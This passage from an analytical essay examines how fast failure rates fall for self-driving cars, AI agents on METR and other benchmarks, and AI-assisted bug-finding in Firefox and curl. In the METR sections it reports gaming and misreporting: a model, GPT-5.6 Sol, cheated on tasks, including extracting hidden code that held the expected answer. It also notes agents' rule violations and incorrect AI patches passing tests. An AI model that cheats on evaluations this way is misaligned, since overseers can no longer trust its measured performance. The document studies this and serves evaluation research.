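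Zhao and colleagues' 2019 analysis of 51 months of Waymo reports is a better test, because one of its eight models was Goel and Okumoto's, in which the failure rate falls exponentially from the start. That model predicted longer distances to the next disengagement than the others did, even after the researchers had corrected every model for its past errors. It was also less accurate than the four corrected models they compared it with over roughly the last 128 of the 528 disengagements. Before any correction, the least biased forecasts came from Musa and Okumoto's model, in which the failure rate falls roughly as 1/t. The failure rate in Waymo's early record therefore looks more like 1/t than like an exponential.

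The evidence from later years is less clear. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They ranked the curves by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The Gompertz curve scored 0.08 points better than Musa and Okumoto's for Waymo, a negligible difference, and almost four points better for Cruise, which is moderate evidence in its favour. None of the standard curves fitted Pony AI's disengagements well, and a constant rate fitted Zoox's best.

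These fits don't contradict the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues modeled the failure rate per mile as a function of the calendar date, while Merkel modeled it as a function of the total distance driven. If a fleet's total mileage grows exponentially, a failure rate that is inversely proportional to that mileage falls exponentially over time.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether some cars in a fleet disengaged more often per mile than others, and found almost no sign of it. We would expect this if most failures come from software that all the cars share.

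### Months per nine

In their 2026 review, Pan and colleagues reexamined the same four companies and adjusted the monthly disengagement counts for miles driven. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Pan and colleagues also allowed for more month-to-month variation in the counts than chance would explain, and they assumed that each company's rate changed by a constant percentage per month. The last column of the table extrapolates those percentages to a full nine.

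| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Time for one nine, if the trend held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 12,100 | no clear decline |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 8,300 | 32 months |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 4,400 | 16 months |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 1,700 | no decline |

Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, or one nine every 32 months. That figure is an extrapolation, because the rate fell between five- and sixfold over the two years, less than the tenfold fall needed for a nine. Allowing for chance, Cruise's time per nine could be anywhere from two to four years, and Pony AI's from ten months to three years. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, but the data were also consistent with no decline, and Pan and colleagues thought it more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

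Pony AI is the only one of the four whose disengagement rate may have fallen more than tenfold. Hong and colleagues estimated that it fell from about ten disengagements per 1,000 miles to 0.1 in two years, or two nines. But all the disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, so the starting rate is very uncertain.

Karpathy recalled gaining two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, or one every 20 to 30 months, which is close to Cruise's figure. The agreement may be a coincidence, since nobody knows whether he was counting the same kind of failure as Cruise.

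The months per nine can't be used to test whether the decline was exponential, because Pan and colleagues assumed that it was. Comparing the rates with the total distance driven gives a rough check. Between the end of 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's total in California about tripled, while Hong and colleagues estimate that its disengagement rate roughly halved. Cruise's total grew tenfold and its rate fell to about a quarter. Both rates therefore fell somewhat more slowly than 1/t, where t is the total distance driven.

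That comparison leaves out a lot of testing. Merkel noted that Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which did not require companies to disclose disengagements, and that the company also tested on a private track and in simulation. Engineers could take one awkward incident from the road and simulate many variations of it. If Waymo ran the same amount of simulation for every road mile, road miles would still be a fair measure of exposure, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

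### Failures with different causes

In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) separated Waymo's disengagements in San Francisco by cause. Disengagements that Waymo attributed to software became more frequent for about six months, then much less frequent. A power law fitted this rise and fall badly. Jäger and colleagues did not know which software versions the cars were running, so they could not connect the fall to a particular update.

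Disengagements caused by perception failures, where a camera, radar or laser scanner did not detect something accurately, did not become less frequent. After about 100 days, their rate was nearly constant at about one per car every four years. Measured per mile, the rate rose among cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles.

If both patterns continued, the total would eventually level off, as in Bastani and Chen's model. The San Francisco data are too sparse to show that Waymo's total leveled off, but they suggest that a forecast of total disengagements could miss an error floor in one category.

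### Crashes without a driver

Disengagement rates mean much less once a company removes the driver. Jäger and colleagues found records of 14 disengagements in about 1.24 million miles by Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco up to February 2024, or one per 89,000 miles. That is a seventh of Waymo's 2017–2019 rate in the table above, but much of the difference may be because there was no driver to take over when they felt uneasy.

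Crashes are a better measure here, and self-driving cars have now driven enough miles to make that measure useful. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates, counting every crash regardless of fault. The company did the analysis itself, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, that the reinsurer Swiss Re took part in some of it, and that federal authorities receive the crash data. The figures in the first two rows of the next table come from two trade publication articles, Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are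 almost four times safer* and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The eWeek article described a peer-reviewed study.

| Driverless miles so far | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with an airbag opening | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 73% | 84% | – | Highways News |
| 56 million | – | – | 85% | eWeek |
| 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% | Waymo |
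| 220 million | – | 82% | 94% | Waymo |
| 270 million | 82% | – | 95% | Waymo |

In the last row, the reduction in injury crashes is 841 crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, or one per 260,000 miles, while Waymo had about 185, or one per 1.5 million miles. That is a gain of about three-quarters of a nine over human drivers.

Waymo's gain over its own earlier record is much smaller. Each figure covers all the miles since the start, so recent improvements show up slowly, but we can subtract one total from the next to isolate the recent miles. Over the latest 100 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate was between 16% and 20% of the human rate, about the same as before. It was 27% in the first 22 million miles, but that figure is based on only about 20 crashes, so chance may explain part of the difference.

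The airbag figures did not improve between 22 million and 220 million miles. If the rate had begun to fall as 1/t after the first 22 million, the figure for the whole distance would have reached about 95% by 220 million miles, instead of 82%. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo changed the mix of cities and how it combined them between these updates. But only a very large change of method could hide a tenfold decline in the rate.

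Serious crashes may be an exception. Waymo estimated that over 220 million miles it had 94% fewer of them than human drivers would have had, or 47 fewer, which implies about 50 for human drivers and three for Waymo. By the same arithmetic, Waymo had about two in the first 56 million miles and has had only one in the 214 million since. This looks like a steep fall, but even if the crash rate had never changed, at least two of the three crashes would happen in the first 56 million miles about one time in nine. There are too few crashes to estimate a time per nine.

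### Why the crash rate might stop falling

Other drivers are one likely reason. Jäger and colleagues read reports of 21 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco between March 2022 and February 2024, and judged the Waymo car to be at fault in five. In most of the 21, the Waymo car was standing still in traffic when another vehicle hit it. Careful driving can prevent some crashes that other people's mistakes would cause, but it can't stop a driver from running into a car waiting at a red light. If three-quarters of crashes are of this kind, even perfect driving would remove only about a quarter of all crashes, far less than the 90% needed for a nine.

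The reductions in particular types of crash fit this explanation. The study that eWeek described found 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. The car's own behaviour probably matters more in these crashes than in the average crash.

Counting only crashes that were the car's fault measures the software better, but leaves far fewer crashes to count. Jäger and colleagues compared Waymo with human ride-hail drivers, who had one crash per 15,400 miles on San Francisco streets with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour. They assumed that the human drivers were at fault in half of their crashes, or about one at-fault crash per 30,800 miles. Waymo had five at-fault crashes in 1.24 million miles, or one per 248,000 miles, which is about an eighth of the human drivers' rate.

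On the same assumption, human drivers had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 170,000 miles. Waymo had at most two such crashes. With two crashes, it needed 6.3 times 170,000 miles, or about 1.07 million miles, to show at 95% confidence that it was better than these drivers, and its record was just long enough. However, Jäger and colleagues had to judge fault from brief reports, which often left out details such as speed.

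The failure rate can also stay level because the company takes on harder driving. If Waymo moves into denser traffic or a new city whenever its cars are safe enough for it, the added difficulty offsets the improvements in the software, and the crash rate hardly changes. The published totals can't show whether this or an error floor keeps the rate level.

### New cities

A new city has unfamiliar junctions, weather and driving habits. We would expect the failure rate to jump at first and then fall as engineers deal with the new problems, as we would for a program that gets a new tester. Waymo's record shows no such jump, but one could easily have happened without showing up in it.

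Waymo's September 2025 update made no comparison with human drivers for Atlanta or Mountain View because its cars had driven too few miles there (Waymo, 2025). The cars had been in no reportable crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, both of which only damaged property. By March 2026, they had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers at Waymo's average benchmark would have about one serious-injury crash in that distance, so even if Waymo had none, that would be weak evidence that its cars are safer. Human drivers would have about 20 crashes with any injury, and Waymo would have about four if it drove as well as it does elsewhere. If its cars were twice as dangerous in Atlanta, they would have about eight, and the difference between four and eight could be due to chance.

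The combined figure for all cities is even less sensitive to a high crash rate in one city. Atlanta accounted for about 2.4% of Waymo's miles in March 2026. If the injury crash rate there were three times as high as elsewhere, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81%.

Larger fleets gather evidence faster. By the time it had driven 170 million miles, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. In the earlier example, an assessor with 99% confidence in an update required 19 million miles without a death after it. Waymo can drive that far in less than five weeks at that pace. It had driven 80 million miles in Phoenix by March 2026, so it can gather such evidence for driving there. A small service in a new city would need years to gather as much.

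### Training, maps and remote help

All these crash rates measure a whole service, and the trained model is one part of it. Quartz reports that, according to analysts, Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. A map can show the car where the lanes and traffic lights are, so the car doesn't have to work everything out from its cameras. Remote staff can also end automated driving, and a company can keep its cars off roads or out of storms they would handle badly. Each of these measures lowers the failure rate without improving the model.

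Comparing Waymo with people on similar streets removes part of the advantage Waymo gets from choosing easy roads, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from training. To find out, an outside researcher would need to know what changed in each update and how often the cars failed before and after it. Neither the disengagement reports nor the crash totals include this information. Comparing two companies is even harder. Waymo pointed out in 2023 that a fair comparison has to account for road types, traffic, pedestrians, weather and hours of operation.

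The same limits apply to using driving to predict how quickly a model alone can gain nines. Cruise's 32 months per nine reflects any changes its engineers made to maps, sensors and routes, as well as to the software. If changes outside the software accounted for much of the improvement, a model without them would take longer. A system that can be trained and tested mostly in simulation might take less time, because it would not have to wait for cars to drive enough miles.

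## What AI agents show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents can gather experience faster than cars, but the public knows much less about how often they fail. Air Canada's chatbot once gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, but to calculate its failure rate we would also need to know how many questions it had answered. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely include such figures. They suggest public registers showing how many people use each system and for how many hours of tasks.

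Most evidence about agents' failure rates therefore comes from tests. The longest series is by METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own.

### Time horizons

METR's current test has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and timed them, then estimated the length of the rest. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

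For each model, METR fits the curve

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
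| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR (2026) published the first four of these horizons in January. The last comes from a March 2026 METR note, published after a statistical correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The horizon grew about 200-fold in under three years. METR estimated in January that it had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. An earlier version of the test, with 170 tasks, gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the estimated pace depends partly on the choice of tasks.

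Estimates of individual horizons are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from twelve hours to about seven if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. One of the original study's main authors reported in a METR note of January 2026 that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer, and only about two minutes for making coffee.

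The best models have since become too capable for the test. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, which often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

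### Horizons at 80% success

Many jobs need a success rate far above 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Both grew at nearly the same pace, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has too few tasks to measure them.

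The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Part of this gap comes from the shape of METR's curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and the curve can allow for such failures only by becoming flatter, which widens the gap. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, so a longer 50% horizon doesn't always mean a more reliable model.

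### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one adjustable number. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, again in human working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. The agent then completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/h),

just as a radioactive atom with a half-life of h survives for a time t. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks, because it has to get through every hour without a fatal mistake.

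The hazard rate is ln 2/h, where h is the horizon, so doubling the horizon halves the failure rate. On this model, GPT-4 failed about 12 times per hour of human work and Opus 4.6 about once every 17 hours. Reliability therefore improved by more than two nines in 35 months, or one nine every 15 months. At Cruise's rate of improvement, one nine would have taken 32 months.

The same formula gives an agent's horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. The 99% horizon is ln 0.99/ln 0.5, or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. Each further nine of reliability takes another two years.

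Ord thought his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, but he judged this from graphs, without a formal comparison. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers more direct support from 10,664 runs on computer-generated tasks of different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, a constant chance of failure at each step best described how success declined as tasks got longer. In the others, success collapsed beyond a certain length, and strong models were almost perfect until then.

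### Evidence that the rate changes

If the hazard rate were constant, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be nearly four hours instead of 70 minutes. Hamilton (2026) also doubted that a two-day task differs from a two-hour one only in length. He fitted a Weibull curve, in which the success rate is

e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model.

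This convinced Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He estimated k at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people, and noted that the models' k had hardly changed as they improved. The table shows how much k matters for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Longest task if the hazard rate is constant | Longest task if k is 0.6 |
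|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | under 1 second |

If k is 0.6, doubling the horizon cuts failures on short tasks by only about a third. The 200-fold growth in the horizon from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would then add about 1.4 nines of reliability, or one nine every 25 months, instead of 2.3.

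Even these figures depend on the choice of curve. Ord noted that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, although METR's fits the data slightly better. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A falling hazard rate may mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they get further into a task, but the same curve appears if each task has a constant hazard rate and some tasks are much harder than others. Agents fail most of the hard tasks whatever their length, and the easy ones keep the success rate up on long tasks. The same mixture of exponentials makes a program's failure rate fall as a power law when its faults differ in size.

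Tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In METR's data, people completed about half of 90-minute tasks and over 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict 6%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord pointed out that combining the results of people with different abilities would also produce this pattern.

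Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve can't distinguish between these explanations if β is 1 or less, meaning the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Repeated runs can help tell them apart. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on an equally difficult two-hour task, because the total risk is the same.

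For the median leading model in METR's newer data, the matching length was about 1.4 hours instead of two. This suggests either that the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's fit seemed to show, or that difficulty grows faster than human working time. The evidence is fragile, because none of the ten leading models showed a clear difference when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones, which nobody has checked. Zhao's firmer conclusion is that METR's data don't show the hazard rate falling within a task.

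The time it takes to add another nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, depends more on the mixture of hazard rates across tasks than on what causes that mixture. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of completing a task, halving its hazard rate, which doubles its time horizon, raises that chance only to about 3%. Such tasks keep causing failures through several doublings of the horizon, so the overall failure rate falls more slowly than the hazard rate on any one task.

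### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Time horizons leave out much of what users need from an agent, such as getting the same result twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times and measured four qualities.

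| Quality | What the researchers measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs had the same result, took similar steps and cost about the same | little improvement |
| Robustness | how much accuracy fell when they reworded requests, changed data formats or made tools fail | modest gains on reworded requests; the rest was already high |
| Predictability | how well the agent's stated confidence matched its results | confidence closer to actual accuracy, but on GAIA no better at separating right answers from wrong |
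| Safety | how often and how seriously the agent broke rules, as judged by a language model | markedly fewer violations |

An overall score combining the first three improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Part of this gap comes from how consistency is scored. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, so an agent can become more useful and less consistent at the same time. The score rises again as p approaches 1, reaching 0.96 at a 99% success rate. Low consistency may therefore be a stage that models pass through as they improve, but it does show that current agents are still far from 99% success on many of these tasks.

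Scores between 0 and 1 also make gains near the top look small. This matters most for safety, since Rabanser and colleagues found the lowest violation rates in the most capable recent models. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

METR detected cheating, another kind of misconduct, more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so this rate may not carry over to ordinary use. Even so, the result shows that a model can complete longer tasks than its predecessors and still break rules more often.

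### Small tests and faulty questions

None of these tests is large enough to measure a very low failure rate. If an agent completed all 26 τ-bench tasks, the result would establish with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 11% of similar tasks. Completing all 165 GAIA tasks would lower that limit to just under 2%. Running each task five times adds little information, because an agent that succeeds once on a task will often succeed again.

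METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, which agrees with the 3/p rule. Its whole test has fewer tasks than that.

Faulty tasks set a second limit. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If all 24 marked correct work as wrong, a perfect agent would score 52%. Removing the 24 tasks raised every model's accuracy. It also made the models look less overconfident, because confident correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

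Like any error floor, a few faulty test questions can hide a large improvement. If 2% of a test's questions reject every correct answer, an agent whose true failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1% will have a measured failure rate that falls only from 11.8% to 2.1%. METR notes that on such a test, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Faulty tests can also make agents look more reliable than they are. Some incorrect AI-written patches pass SWE-bench's tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon would have exceeded 270 hours if METR had not looked for cheating. These errors change the result only slightly when accuracy is 50%, but at 99% they can outnumber the agent's real failures.

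### Calendar time and compute

If horizons keep growing and k stays the same, we can calculate how long it takes to cut failures tenfold on short tasks of a fixed length.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Time per nine if the hazard rate is constant | Time per nine if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 21 months | 36 months |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 14 months | 24 months |
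| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months | 16 months |

On the faster trends, agents' failure rates fall tenfold every one to two years. That decline is exponential in calendar time and would reduce failure rates by several powers of ten within a decade. But METR measured the trends at success rates of 50% and 80%, and nobody has tracked an agent's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% on a fixed set of realistic tasks.

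The failure rate on very easy tasks may also have a floor. METR tried a version of its curve in which agents fail even the shortest tasks once in 200 attempts, roughly as often as people slip up on trivial work. This version predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the ordinary curve. If such a floor exists and developers can't lower it, agents will never reach a 99.9% success rate even on the shortest tasks, however long their horizons become.

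The horizons provide even less information about compute, because METR plots them against release dates. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, as in the earlier example, a nine every 15 months would mean that failures fall as compute to the power −1.1, and a nine every 25 months would mean a power of about −0.7. Both are much steeper than the learning curves for loss, whose exponents were all below 0.5 in magnitude.

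That doesn't mean compute prevents failures more effectively than it reduces loss, because the calculation counts every improvement developers made in data, training methods and the software around the model as an effect of compute. METR also points out that developers train their models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade, the kind METR uses in its own test. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would have to train several models the same way with different amounts of compute, then measure how often each fails.

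## Whether AI bug-finding is using up the supply of bugs

In 2026, software developers began using AI agents to search large, heavily tested programs for security vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. One such search found hundreds in Mozilla's web browser Firefox, which experts had been attacking for two decades. If the remaining bugs in an old program were very hard to find, the search should have found few.

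### The case that bugs can run out

Mozilla had previously found vulnerabilities mainly through fuzzing and expert researchers. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It is cheap but reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Expert researchers can reason about the code and find vulnerabilities that fuzzing misses, but such experts are few and the work is slow. These limits favoured attackers, who could spend months looking for a single flaw while Mozilla had to find them all.

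Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in April 2026 that AI was closing this gap. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, he wrote that "the defects are finite" and that developers could now find them all. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview seemed to find every kind of vulnerability that a person could, but it had found none that a top researcher would have missed. Holley thought future models wouldn't find such bugs either, because people design programs like Firefox in separate parts so that other people can understand them.

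The supply of bugs is certainly finite, but we can't infer from that how long it will last. The earlier example program had only 600 faults, yet each additional nine of reliability still took ten times as much testing as the last. Holley's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that AI can find nearly all the faults at an affordable cost. His evidence compares kinds of vulnerability that somebody has already found, so we can't use it to estimate how many individual flaws both people and models have missed.

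Holley also acknowledged in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding bugs may grow at least as fast as the tools improve.

### Firefox's record in 2026

The search began with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic reported that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla fixed the 22 in Firefox 148 and found dozens more soon afterwards, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

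Mozilla then built its own system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The system runs many copies of a model at once, each looking for bugs in a particular file. When a copy finds a possible bug, it writes and runs a test to check whether the bug is real. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful.

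With this system, Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* pointed out that the total is more than twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found. That ratio exaggerates the difference between the models, because the 22 are only from Opus's first two weeks and Mozilla had greatly improved its methods by the time it tried Mythos.

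Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, more than in all of 2025. These included the 271, 41 that outside researchers reported, and another 111 that Mozilla found. Mythos found about a third of those 111, other models found about a third, and fuzzing and other methods found the rest.

More than 100 people contributed code to this effort. For a while, then, progress depended more on fixing bugs than on finding them, as in the early phase of Challet and Le Du's simulation.

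| Period or release | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| 2025, per month | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026, per month | 60–70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Firefox 159 (27 October) | 167 |
| Firefox 160 (10 November) | over 100 |
| Firefox 161 (24 November) | 110 |

Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) gives the figure for Firefox 160, and HeadTopics' *Firefox 161* gives the one for Firefox 161. Firefox 161.0.1, a small update a week later, fixed six ordinary bugs, according to BHMag's *Firefox 161.0.1 est disponible avec son lot de correctifs*.

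Two changes at Mozilla make these numbers hard to compare. Since September, it has released new versions more often, and the last three in the table came two weeks apart. It also now gives every bug its own entry when it publishes fixes, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (October 2026). Mozilla used to group many of the memory bugs it found internally under a single CVE, the number given to each public record of a vulnerability. In Firefox 150, for example, three CVEs covered 316 bugs.

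The number of CVEs would therefore have jumped even if Mozilla had fixed the same number of bugs. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warned against using CVE counts to judge security, partly because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

April's figure of 423 counts individual bugs, so it is roughly comparable with the autumn figures. Firefox 160 and 161 together fixed more than 210 bugs in November, about half as many as in April but at least seven times the monthly rate in 2025. The fall since April may mean that the supply is shrinking, that Mozilla searched less, or that it had cleared a backlog of repairs. Some flaws fixed in Firefox 158 seem to have waited months for repair, judging by their bug report numbers, which Mozilla assigns in order.

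These figures also count repairs, not failures. Attackers may succeed less often after 423 repairs, but the number of repairs doesn't show by how much. In July, The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026) reported two critical flaws in Firefox for which exploit code was already public, though Mozilla knew of no attacks. Mozilla rates a flaw "critical" instead of "high" when the flaw is public or attackers are known to be using it, and makes no technical distinction between the two ratings.

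### What OpenAI found

On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Cyber, a model for finding and confirming vulnerabilities. It had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

A week earlier, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) had attributed dozens of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159 to OpenAI, although its headline credited OpenAI's AI with all of them. Mozilla's own staff reported 102 of the flaws, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24, according to Mozilla's list of fixes as given in Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Thirty-four of OpenAI's 41 were credited to its agent Codex Security and seven to its researcher Amy Burnett.

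The 81 flaws weren't all fixed in Firefox 159 either. Mozilla also credited Burnett in its list for Firefox 158, with nine flaws by Tamindir's count, and in its August list for Firefox 154 (Mozilla, 2026). Even if GPT-6 Cyber found all 50 flaws credited to OpenAI in Firefox 158 and 159, the other 31 must have been fixed in other releases or have been awaiting repair. Help Net Security reported that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the 81, not all. Mozilla credits people and an agent but doesn't name a model, so an earlier OpenAI model may have found some of the 50.

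Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said that GPT-6 Cyber found these flaws even after Mozilla had used several generations of models to make Firefox safer. This suggests that the earlier models missed some flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws, almost half as many as the 180 that Mythos had found for Firefox 150. However, some of the 81 may be in code written since April, in which case Mythos could not have found them.

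### The age of newly found bugs

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, proposed a test that takes this into account. If tools have found nearly all the old bugs in a program, the bugs they find next must be recent. The average age of bugs at the time they are reported should then fall towards zero, and developers should have fewer bugs to fix.

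Stenberg applied the test to curl in 2026. The project records how long each vulnerability was in the code before anyone reported it, but doesn't do this for ordinary bugs. Neither the average nor the median age of vulnerabilities had begun to fall, and neither had the number of bug fixes. He concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but noted that one project is weak evidence.

His graphs would be slow to show an improvement, because they average over every vulnerability in curl's history. Suppose a project has had 200 vulnerabilities with an average age of seven years, and the next 20 average one year. The overall average falls only to about six and a half years. An average of the latest year's reports would show the change much sooner.

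A better tool can also raise the average age at first, because it finds old bugs that earlier tools missed. Developers who check new code with AI before releasing it keep some of the youngest bugs out of the record, which raises the average too. So Stenberg's result is good evidence that curl still had old vulnerabilities, but weak evidence of how fast their number was falling.

Firefox also still had old bugs in April. Of the 12 recently fixed bugs that Mozilla published as examples, one was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla chose the examples partly to show variety, so they don't show how old a typical bug was.

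### How earlier searches slowed down

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied whether old code runs out of vulnerabilities by following the operating system OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since before that period.

People reported these old vulnerabilities less and less often, which suggests that the supply was shrinking, although it could also mean that fewer people were looking. Any shrinkage was slow. The median lifetime of the vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years after the study began, meaning that it took at least that long to find half of them. Even if the number remaining had kept halving at that pace, a tenfold reduction would have taken more than eight and a half years.

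For *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in the same amount of time might require doubling the number of machines, so a steady increase in discoveries takes exponentially more machines.

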